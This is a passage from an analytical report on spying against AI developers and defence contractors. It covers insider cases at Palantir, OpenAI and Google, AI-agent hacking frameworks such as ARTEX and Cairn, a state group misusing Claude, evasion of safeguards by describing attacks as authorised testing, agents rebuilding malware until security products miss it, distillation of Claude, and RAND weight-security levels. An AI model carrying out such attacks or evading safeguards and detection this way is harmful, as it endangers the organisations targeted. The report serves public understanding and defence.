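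A photographed screen might show a planner a feature that Ukraine was about to receive, and a file on someone's weaknesses could help a recruiter. The addresses could help someone frighten or attack the people who maintain Ukraine's targeting software. A Justice Department official called the conduct an attempt at intimidation. The charges don't establish which of these uses the handlers intended.

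An employee exposed the operation. On 3 September D'iu followed her car for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco, running a red light as she tried to lose him. She called 911. Palantir's security cameras had recorded his rented Lexus outside the office on earlier days, and police traced him through the driving licence he had used to rent it. He told them he had wanted to ask her on a date.

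D'iu then changed cars and phone numbers and went to Reno, Nevada, on his handlers' orders. He returned a few weeks later and carried on. The FBI arrested him on 30 October, eight weeks after the chase. Agents traced him partly through Google searches he had made for employees' addresses under his own name.

The court filings don't state whether D'iu's handlers obtained any company data. A person familiar with Palantir's thinking told Reuters that the attempted breach had failed, but the company has an interest in saying so. D'iu faces up to 21 years in prison, according to Justice Department figures in The Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'* (2026), although CBS News gives 16. He was in custody when the indictment became public and had another hearing due on 24 November. Reports of the indictment mention no plea, and the Associated Press could not tell from court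 records whether he had a lawyer.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that it had been there for about two days. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of hiding it.

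The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) lists the company's "government engagements" among the subjects discussed in the room, and these would interest a military planner most. OpenAI supplies models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and a recorder in the room might have captured discussion of which models the company was about to deliver or which uses it had refused.

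The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) identifies the recorder as a thumb-sized development board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card. OpenAI called it sophisticated, though development boards are general-purpose circuit boards for building prototypes. The recorder's contents were encrypted, so OpenAI could not read them at first.

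The room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder. Cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there, according to the Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it used its own AI models to analyse the device and work out who planted it.

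According to the complaint, as described in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, Alfozan had also used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and where executives met. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife had asked how to build, install, disguise and remotely operate a continuous audio recorder. The complaint alleges that on 5 October Alfozan went into the room and looked behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended elsewhere, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, identification and a similar recorder.

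The evidence about Alfozan's motive is mixed. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. "Saudi needs you more then the US", the royal wrote, and Alfozan replied "100", a common way of agreeing. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or do both.

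Investigators also said that Alfozan had used the internal tool to look up OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and Humain, a Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. If those searches show what the recorder was for, the aim was probably commercial, since someone negotiating with OpenAI would benefit from knowing its position in advance. Nothing in the public evidence points to an interest in American military plans.

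Alfozan's lawyers offered innocent explanations for much of this, Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. The lawyers said that he had been a permanent US resident since 2020 and was about to become a citizen, that his wife left the country the day after his arrest because her right to stay was ending, and that the electronic devices in his home monitored heat, water and the cat's litter box. But Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. Tse was troubled that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, which would have left Alfozan with little to lose by fleeing.

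By November, prosecutors had acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that he had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for another state. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew, telling the court, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

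At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have a legitimate reason to keep trade secrets on a computer, but recordings of meetings are harder to explain. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

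### Linwei Ding and theft for copying

Linwei Ding's case is an example of someone spying on an AI developer to build the same technology. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded confidential files, more than 1,000 according to the indictment, to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training models.

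In 2022 Ding discussed becoming technology chief of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document as saying that the founders knew Google's computing platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office.

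Google did not stop the uploads during the year they lasted. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and left the company less than two weeks later.

At his trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets. One of them told the jury, "You can be a bad employee", and said this was not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

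Economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those seven convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding had known or intended this between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023, which probably made the application weaker evidence of his thinking during the uploads.

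The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

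A Chinese planner could have learned little from Ding's files about how American forces find targets or where their software fails. The files would have helped China's armed forces only indirectly, after somebody had raised money, bought chips and built the computers. Ding had to pitch to investors and circulate a business plan, which left evidence for prosecutors, whereas someone who photographs a delivery schedule needs neither a company nor investors.

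Prosecutors charged D'iu with acting as a foreign agent and with stalking, Alfozan with illegal recording and Ding with theft. None of these offences requires proof that a foreign army used the information, so trials are unlikely to show whether one did.

In an older case, described in the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, a jury convicted Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, in August 2022 of acting as an agent of a foreign government. Prosecutors said that he and a colleague had given Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including critics of the government. Saudi Arabia was looking for dissidents, but an employee of an AI developer could look up a military customer's account in much the same way, if the company's systems allowed it.

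### Spy catchers on the payroll

AI companies are hiring people who used to catch spies for governments. According to the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 so far in 2026. OpenAI's hiring rose from 9 in 2025 to 22 this year, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The companies are also growing fast, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the increase reflects greater fear of spies. Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that there aren't enough people with relevant experience to meet demand.

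Both developers have also appointed former senior intelligence officials. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, advises Anthropic on national security. They may help a company understand which governments are interested in it, but they cannot screen the people who attend its meetings.

AI companies are also restricting access within their offices. The Financial Times reported in November that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separates private meeting rooms from public ones, with different access rules for each. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Such barriers limit what one recruited employee can see or overhear, but only if they are enforced. If the allegations against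 Alfozan are true, he entered a room he had no legitimate reason to be in, at a time when no camera covered it.

Insider monitoring software records which files staff open on company systems, from where and when, and alerts a security team to unusual activity, such as someone copying hundreds of documents to a private account. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own employees. The company told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and controls their access.

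Advising staff is the cheapest defence, and the only one of these that helps in a café. An employee who knows about the D'iu case may turn their laptop away from the next table. O'Neill also wants companies to have a way to intervene when an executive won't listen, because by the time a security officer raises concerns the executive "may already be emotionally invested". A junior security officer may hesitate to question the head of the company about a friendship.

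### Whether the defences work

Public evidence on how well these programmes work consists mostly of individual cases, and the best-hidden spies don't appear in it. OpenAI did well to find the recorder within about two days and identify a suspect within days. But the reports of the hearing don't date Alfozan's other recordings. If some of the recorded meetings took place before September, the company had missed a good deal. Google missed a year of uploads. Palantir's cameras helped the police, but only after an employee had noticed the car behind her.

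Staff who report recruitment attempts may matter more than any technology. According to *Russian national indicted for conspiracy to introduce malware into a computer network* (2020), prosecutors accused Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen, of trying to recruit an employee of a Nevada company to install malware on its network and extract data. The attempt failed because the employee reported it.

Monitoring also produces mostly false alarms because insiders are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, two of whom are insiders, and its software flags 90 percent of insiders and 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it would flag 1.8 insiders and about 50 innocent people.

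share of alerts that are correct = 1.8 / (1.8 + 50) ≈ 3.5%

Only about one alert in 29 is correct, even though the software sounds accurate. The company therefore needs investigators who can clear people quickly and discreetly. If it suspends everyone the software flags, it will lose or alienate dozens of loyal staff for each spy it catches.

A company could try to reduce the false alarms by concentrating on employees from particular countries. This has some logic, because governments do put pressure on citizens through relatives at home, and Alfozan's recruiter appealed to his country's need for him. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 employees come from a country of concern, and that each of them is five times as likely to be an insider as a colleague from elsewhere. This ratio is a guess, and a company would struggle to measure the real one.

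expected insiders among the 500 = 2 × (500 × 5) / (500 × 5 + 4,500) ≈ 0.7

On these assumptions, about 699 of every 700 people in the group are loyal, and a company that watched only this group would miss nearly two-thirds of its insiders. Nationality alone is a very weak sign, though it can add a little weight to an alert backed by other evidence. Some citizens spy too. In November 2026 British police arrested a US Army officer, Lieutenant Colonel Brandon Tyner, in England on suspicion of trying to pass sensitive information to Russia. He has not been convicted.

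Public accusations can also go further than the evidence supports. When the FBI arrested Alfozan, the attorney general, Todd Blanche, described an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" and a serious threat to national security. Six weeks later, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence of espionage. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage, but seven months later the judge ruled that no rational jury could have done so on the evidence. Ding's theft convictions stand and Alfozan has yet to face trial, so neither case is an example of a wholly false accusation. But both show how easily a charge against a foreign employee can be treated as a case of spying for a foreign government.

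Besides fairness and the effect on foreign-born staff generally, companies have a practical reason to be careful. A foreign service is often most likely to approach employees who have family, friends or former colleagues in its country, and the company needs those employees to report any approach. Engineers who expect the security team to treat a message from a cousin in Riyadh or Shanghai as evidence against them have good reason not to mention it.

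## Spying through networks, suppliers and customer accounts

Hackers can work from a country that won't extradite them, so they run less risk of arrest than someone who hides a recorder or waits outside an office. They may read a company's email for months without meeting any of its staff. They can also break into a smaller company that their target trusts, or sign up as ordinary customers of an AI service.

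### Break-ins at defence contractors

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base*, published in February 2026, surveys how states and criminals attack arms makers and their suppliers. The Hacker News (2026) lists its main themes: attacks on companies whose technology is used in Ukraine, approaches to employees through the hiring process, Chinese break-ins through devices at the edge of a network, and the danger to supply chains from breaches at manufacturers.

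Edge devices are the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways that connect a company's network to the internet. They usually can't run the security software that companies use to monitor staff computers. Google counted more than two dozen previously unknown flaws in such devices that Chinese espionage groups had exploited since 2020. An intruder in a gateway may see who logs in and use their credentials to get further into the network. Even a company that finds the break-in often has no record of what the intruder read, so it may not know which secrets it has lost.

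Several governments' hackers are interested in drones. The Russian theft of a drone's vision software, described earlier, is an unusually detailed example of what they can get. Iranian and North Korean groups more often pose as recruiters. Google described an Iranian group that offered aerospace workers a CV-writing program that installed malware on their computers. The hackers could then reach whatever the worker could, including the employer's files if the worker used a work laptop.

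North Korea also places remote workers in Western companies, including at least one defence contractor that develops equipment that uses AI. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice said that someone overseas, working with one of these remote-work schemes, had got into the California contractor's laptop and files in early 2024. Some of the files contained technical data that US law bars companies from exporting without permission. Accomplices in the United States kept employers' laptops in their homes so that the workers appeared to be in the country.

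This is one of the closest public cases to the theft of military AI secrets, but the Justice Department did not name the company or say what its equipment did. North Korea runs these schemes largely to earn wages, so the data theft may have been incidental. No public evidence shows that the data reached the North Korean armed forces.

Google's analysts do not think military planning is the usual purpose of spying on contractors. Luke McNamara, their deputy chief analyst, says in Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption* (2026) that hackers who attack government agencies often want immediate intelligence, sometimes to support forces in battle. He says those who attack contractors more often want research to copy, or a foothold they could use in a war to slow weapons production. The Russian campaign against transport companies is an exception,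 and the distinction is hard to apply where a contractor runs a government's own system.

### The breach of Cloud One

Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, combines computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. The contractor Leidos replaced SAIC as its main operator in 2025. In late November 2026, three people told Reuters that hackers had broken into it, according to Global News' *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*.

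One program on Cloud One tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations worldwide. Another combines air-defence radar and other data from across North America. YAC News' *Hackers breach Air Force Cloud One administrative layer* (2026) adds that the platform can host work classified up to "secret" and supplies applications to US Transportation Command, whose contractors Chinese hackers had targeted a decade earlier. An enemy who could read the munitions records would know how many weapons each base had and could watch them move before an operation.

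One of Reuters' sources said the intruders used a software flaw to reach the platform's control plane, the management layer where administrators create servers, change their settings and decide who may use them. Someone with access to it could in theory check whether aircraft were ready to fly or follow the movement of spare parts. Control over who may open a program doesn't show that the hackers opened one, and nobody has said publicly that they did. Reuters could not establish who they were, how far they got or whether they took anything.

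The accounts also differ on when the Air Force found the breach. Reuters' sources said that staff had discovered it within the previous month or so, during work to upgrade the platform. Federal News Network's source said that the Air Force and its contractors had found it earlier in the year while fixing a flaw. Neither account gives the date when the hackers got in. As of October 2025, Cloud One also hosted the database that Air Force security teams search for signs of hacking. If the intruders could alter that database, investigators would have trouble reconstructing what they had done, though no source has suggested that the intruders altered it.

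In response to the discovery, the Air Force stopped moving programs to Cloud One and blocked updates to those already there. This kept staff from installing security fixes while technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.

### What automation changes

Delays in installing security fixes have become more dangerous because hackers now use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but only a few of the attempts succeeded, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. China's embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

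Anyone can now download the software for such an attack. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a tool for organisations to test their own defences. It relies on commercial AI models, most often cheap ones from DeepSeek that rarely refuse when the user describes the work as authorised testing. The engineer withdrew ARTEX in October after hackers began to misuse it, but copies remain available, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Cairn, a similar tool, gives the model a goal and a list of the facts it has confirmed so far. The model picks one action, Cairn adds the result to the list, and the cycle repeats until the model reaches the goal or runs out of actions to try, or the operator stops it.

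CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that these tools attack the same weaknesses as human hackers, such as unpatched flaws and poorly protected accounts, but do so faster and against more organisations. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, whereas attacks with ARTEX could exceed 1,500. At those rates, an intrusion that needs 800 commands would take a person 20 hours and ARTEX about half an hour. This overstates ARTEX's advantage, since agents waste many commands on attempts that an expert would skip. But the FBI has seen ARTEX users go from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours.

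CrowdStrike's figures come from a Chinese espionage group that it calls Vapor Panda. From 17 October 2026 the group used a single ARTEX installation against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries and US defence and semiconductor companies. Transcripts show an operator giving the models instructions in Chinese at decision points. For one intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that criminals resell stolen access to AI models for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens. At those prices the reading would have cost between $140 and $35,000, a small sum for a state.

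Vapor Panda's success rate is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had installed malware or done similar work inside nine organisations, fewer than 5 percent of the targets. It also told CyberScoop that about 140 targets, or 70 percent, had either confirmed breaches or signs of one that it accepted with moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike has not said which defence companies were among them or what the hackers took.

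A campaign that used Cairn gives a better idea of what such attacks obtain. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, who described it in Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), think with moderate confidence that one person or a small team was collecting intelligence for China. The attackers targeted at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026 and got into, or took data from, ten of them. Three of the targets worked in defence or defence policy. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), a sign-up page linked to a defence-policy programme exposed about 500 user records, some with military or government email addresses. A spy could use such a list to decide whom to approach, though it contains no plans.

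Cairn also appears in the November issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly review of how hackers use AI. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) highlights one case from the review, and NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* identifies the tool used in that case as Cairn. Neither article names a victim or says what the attackers took.

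### Who now gets a hacker's attention

When skilled hackers were scarce, they had reason to concentrate on the largest contractors, and everyone else mostly faced automated scans for the same few flaws. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that AI agents remove this limit because they can examine any organisation's in-house software, forgotten websites and old code in detail. A small company that makes one valve for a missile can no longer rely on obscurity to protect it.

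Agents also make old stolen data more useful. In an attack on a Greek government organisation, Vapor Panda's operator gave the agents a file exported from the organisation's mail server in 2022. The file contained security keys that the organisation had probably not changed since, and the agents used them to read mailboxes, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Most intelligence services hold far more stolen files than their staff can test, and agents could work through them.

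Google says the tools currently "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic that defenders can recognise. A victim who notices that a schedule has been stolen can change it, so the theft is useful only if the spy acts first. Roth says an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour. A hacker could copy a list of munitions in that hour, but moving the munitions would take much longer.

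The trade-off between automation and staying hidden may not last. According to Anthropic, the Russian group that stole the drone software had AI agents check whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it.

On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of also using ARTEX to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and the FBI use. China's embassy told Reuters that China opposes hacking, and accused others of spreading disinformation, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* adds that it remains unclear how extensive the breaches were. It is also unclear whether the hackers chose these networks or found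 them open while trying many others. If they found them open, the breaches would be weaker evidence of Chinese intentions, but the hackers could have read the same files either way.

### Engineers in China and their American escorts

A company can protect its own network well and still lose information through a supplier that has legitimate access. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon. US rules required people handling the sensitive but unclassified data on these systems to be citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore hired Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", to act as intermediaries between the engineers and the systems.

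An engineer in China would describe the work needed, and an escort would enter the engineer's commands into the Pentagon's system, so the engineer never logged in. But many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers not to be malicious but could not really tell. Someone who can't read the code may struggle to distinguish a command that repairs a server from one that also sends a copy of its files elsewhere.

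Microsoft said that its staff and contractors followed government requirements, that engineers abroad had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had further checks on their requests. Within days of the article, it said that engineers in China would no longer provide technical help for the Pentagon's cloud. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of the department's other cloud suppliers. In August he sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, demanded an outside audit of the escort programme at the company's expense, and announced a separate Pentagon investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code.

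ProPublica did not report that any engineer had stolen data or tampered with a system, and most were presumably doing their jobs. But the arrangement was a risk because Chinese law lets the authorities demand help from citizens and companies. An intelligence service that wanted to know about the Pentagon's systems could have turned to engineers who had a routine reason to ask about them. An engineer who maintains a server could learn how it is built and when it fails without seeing any documents on it. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Pentagon, told ProPublica that he had not known about the programme and probably should have.

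### A contractor's access to an unreleased model

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that a handful of people from a private online group had been using it since the day of the announcement. One of them had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic had named earlier models.

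Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. A member of the group reported to have gained access told Bloomberg that they liked trying new models and had not used this one for hacking. The group could query the model but, by these accounts, did not obtain its weights. The published accounts do not show whether anyone else used the same route without being noticed.

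Hobbyists had reached a model that Anthropic was trying to keep from hostile states, using one contractor's login and a good guess. An intelligence service could have used the same access to look for flaws in its enemies' software, or to learn months early what Anthropic's customers would be able to do. That access would not have extended to the Pentagon's version of Claude, which runs on separate networks. Still, the incident suggests that the contractors who test, host or support a military model deserve as much attention as its developer.

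### Why the weakest supplier matters most

Hackers often prefer to break into a supplier because one breach can give them access to many of its customers. In October 2026 a Chinese-aligned group used the AI hacking tool ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise, whose cloud backup service many companies rely on. The FBI said that the breach gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes this as the number the group tried to enter, and says that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that it had compromised.

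The supplier may have no connection with defence. Anthropic found that the Russian group that targeted drone makers broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Guests who connected could receive malware on their laptops or phones, and the hackers combined data from those devices with the hotels' guest records to choose whom to pursue. They were particularly interested in people associated with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. A drone company can inspect its parts suppliers, but it is unlikely to be able to inspect every hotel its engineers stay in.

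A rough calculation shows why improving the best-protected company achieves so little. Suppose a large contractor shares a delivery schedule with 20 subcontractors. Each year the large contractor has a 2 percent chance of losing it to hackers, and each subcontractor has a 10 percent chance. The schedule stays secret only if all 21 companies keep it:

chance of a leak = 1 − (0.98 × 0.90²⁰) ≈ 88%

If the large contractor halves its risk to 1 percent, the chance of a leak is still about 88 percent. If all the subcontractors instead halve theirs to 5 percent, it falls to 65 percent. If the contractor instead sends the schedule to only five of them, the chance of a leak falls to 42 percent with no change in anybody's security.

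The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the companies' failures are independent, which they often aren't because many small companies use the same backup service or remote-access software. Shared software makes it less likely that at least one company will suffer a breach in a given year, but more likely that many will suffer one together. A weak supplier can lose only what it holds or can reach. A workshop that receives the dimensions of one bracket can't leak the launch plan. The danger is greatest when a poorly protected company receives a whole file for convenience, or holds a login to another company's network.

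The problem gets worse because agents that can break into five subcontractors can also combine the parts of a schedule that each one holds.

### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can open an account with an AI service can learn from its model without breaking into anything. One way is distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

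The copier first writes a large number of questions that cover the skills it wants, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher model and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, because the student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answers alone. It then removes poor or repeated answers and trains the student on the remaining pairs. Finally, it tests the student and writes more questions on the subjects where the student still does worse than the teacher.

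Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's. Suppose both models must choose the next word in "The vehicle in the picture is a". The teacher gives "truck" a probability of 0.70, "tank" 0.25 and "tractor" 0.05. The student starts with 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. A common measure of the mismatch multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the natural logarithm of the student's:

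mismatch = −(0.70 ln 0.40 + 0.25 ln 0.40 + 0.05 ln 0.20) ≈ 0.95

The lowest possible value is about 0.75, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Over millions of words, training changes the student's weights a little at a time to move the value towards that minimum.

Most commercial services show only the words the model produced, so the copier has to infer the probabilities from samples. If it asks the same question 100 times, its estimate of the 0.70 probability will typically be off by nearly 5 percentage points. With 10,000 answers, the typical error falls to about half a point. Copiers usually spread their effort over many different questions, but they still need a large number of answers, and that exposes them.

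### Anthropic's figures and the accused companies' answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges, in violation of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it mainly wanted to copy |
|---|---|---|
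| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and managing several tools at once |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account might look normal. Anthropic said it linked the accounts through internet addresses, payment details and similar patterns of use. They often worked through resellers that mixed copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

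Google saw similar attempts to copy its Gemini models. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one attempt that used more than 100,000 questions to try to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning. According to iAfrica, this kind of copying misuses legitimate access to a service rather than breaking into it. Google attributed the attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, not to government hackers.

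American agencies put more emphasis on China. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the joint warning by the NSA, CISA and the FBI in September 2026 was about AI companies based in China. A warning about companies is not the same as a claim that Chinese intelligence ordered the copying.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer reporters' requests for comment on Anthropic's figures. In material published with a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had responded to an earlier accusation by OpenAI. They wrote that the web pages they trained on contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so their model might have learned from these indirectly, but that they had not deliberately added such answers. This is plausible for a model trained on much of the public internet, but it would not explain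 thousands of fraudulent accounts, if Anthropic has identified their users correctly.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that an account of Chinese copying helps to justify. Outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to the companies. Its figures also don't show how much the student models gained. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would contain about 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, nearly a thousand times as many. Distillation on this scale can add skills to a capable model, but it can't replace the work of building one.

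### What a copied model is worth to a planner

Distillation does not by itself reveal military plans. The model being copied answers from what it learned in training, and Anthropic's staff cannot read what the Pentagon asks on its classified networks. A planner would learn nothing about where American forces are going from sixteen million exchanges about coding.

An enemy could still use the copy as a stand-in model. The enemy could also put its trial questions to the public Claude, but Anthropic might then see them, as it saw the handbooks on US ships.

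How well a student model can stand in for Claude depends on the questions used to train it. A student that learned to write software from Claude may not share Claude's mistakes in reading a satellite image. Moonshot did try to copy Claude's computer vision, which is closer to what a military planner would want. But the military's version of Claude differed from the public one, and Maven probably no longer uses Claude. An enemy couldn't use customer accounts to copy the vision models that find vehicles in drone video, because the public can't open accounts with them. For most purposes an enemy would learn more from an open-weight model that the Pentagon is known to use.

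Copying a model matters more to what an enemy's forces can do. A Chinese company that improves its model by distillation, which means training it on another model's outputs, may sell it to the Chinese military. The improved model may also answer harmful requests that the other model would refuse.

A planner would gain much more from taking over a real customer's account. Many hackers already steal access to AI services. In several cases that Google's incident responders handled in 2026, intruders ran up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in a day. Anthropic described another case in which criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. These thieves wanted computing power and, as far as the published accounts show, ignored the victims' own work.

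A spy who stole a customer's account would use it as little as possible and read its history. An access key usually lets its holder only send new requests, but the login of an engineer who uses a chatbot at work may give access to months of saved conversations, including the documents the engineer pasted into them. The spy would not have to break through the AI developer's security, and the developer might mistake the spy's login for the engineer signing in from a new laptop.

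## Protecting AI developers against states

An intruder in a customer's account can read what that customer has written, but needs the weights to steal the model itself. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed a scale that officials and journalists still use to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways of stealing the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one.

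### Five attackers and five levels

The study sorts attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes the protection that should defeat most operations by one class of attacker. The table gives rough upper limits on the staff, time and money for each class, as restated in a RAND follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

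| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Main additions at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 person, several days, $1,000 | Two-step login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | 1 skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews |
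| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced people, several months, $1 million | Few central copies, restricted tools for using the weights, an insider programme |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

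The levels differ in more than the attacker's budget, because state hackers can also use legal cover, intercepted communications and infrastructure that their service built over decades. The leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 should stop. The protection a company needs therefore depends on how badly a government wants what the company holds. A firm that trains a detector for one drone may never be a top priority, but a developer whose weights cost billions of dollars to produce could be.

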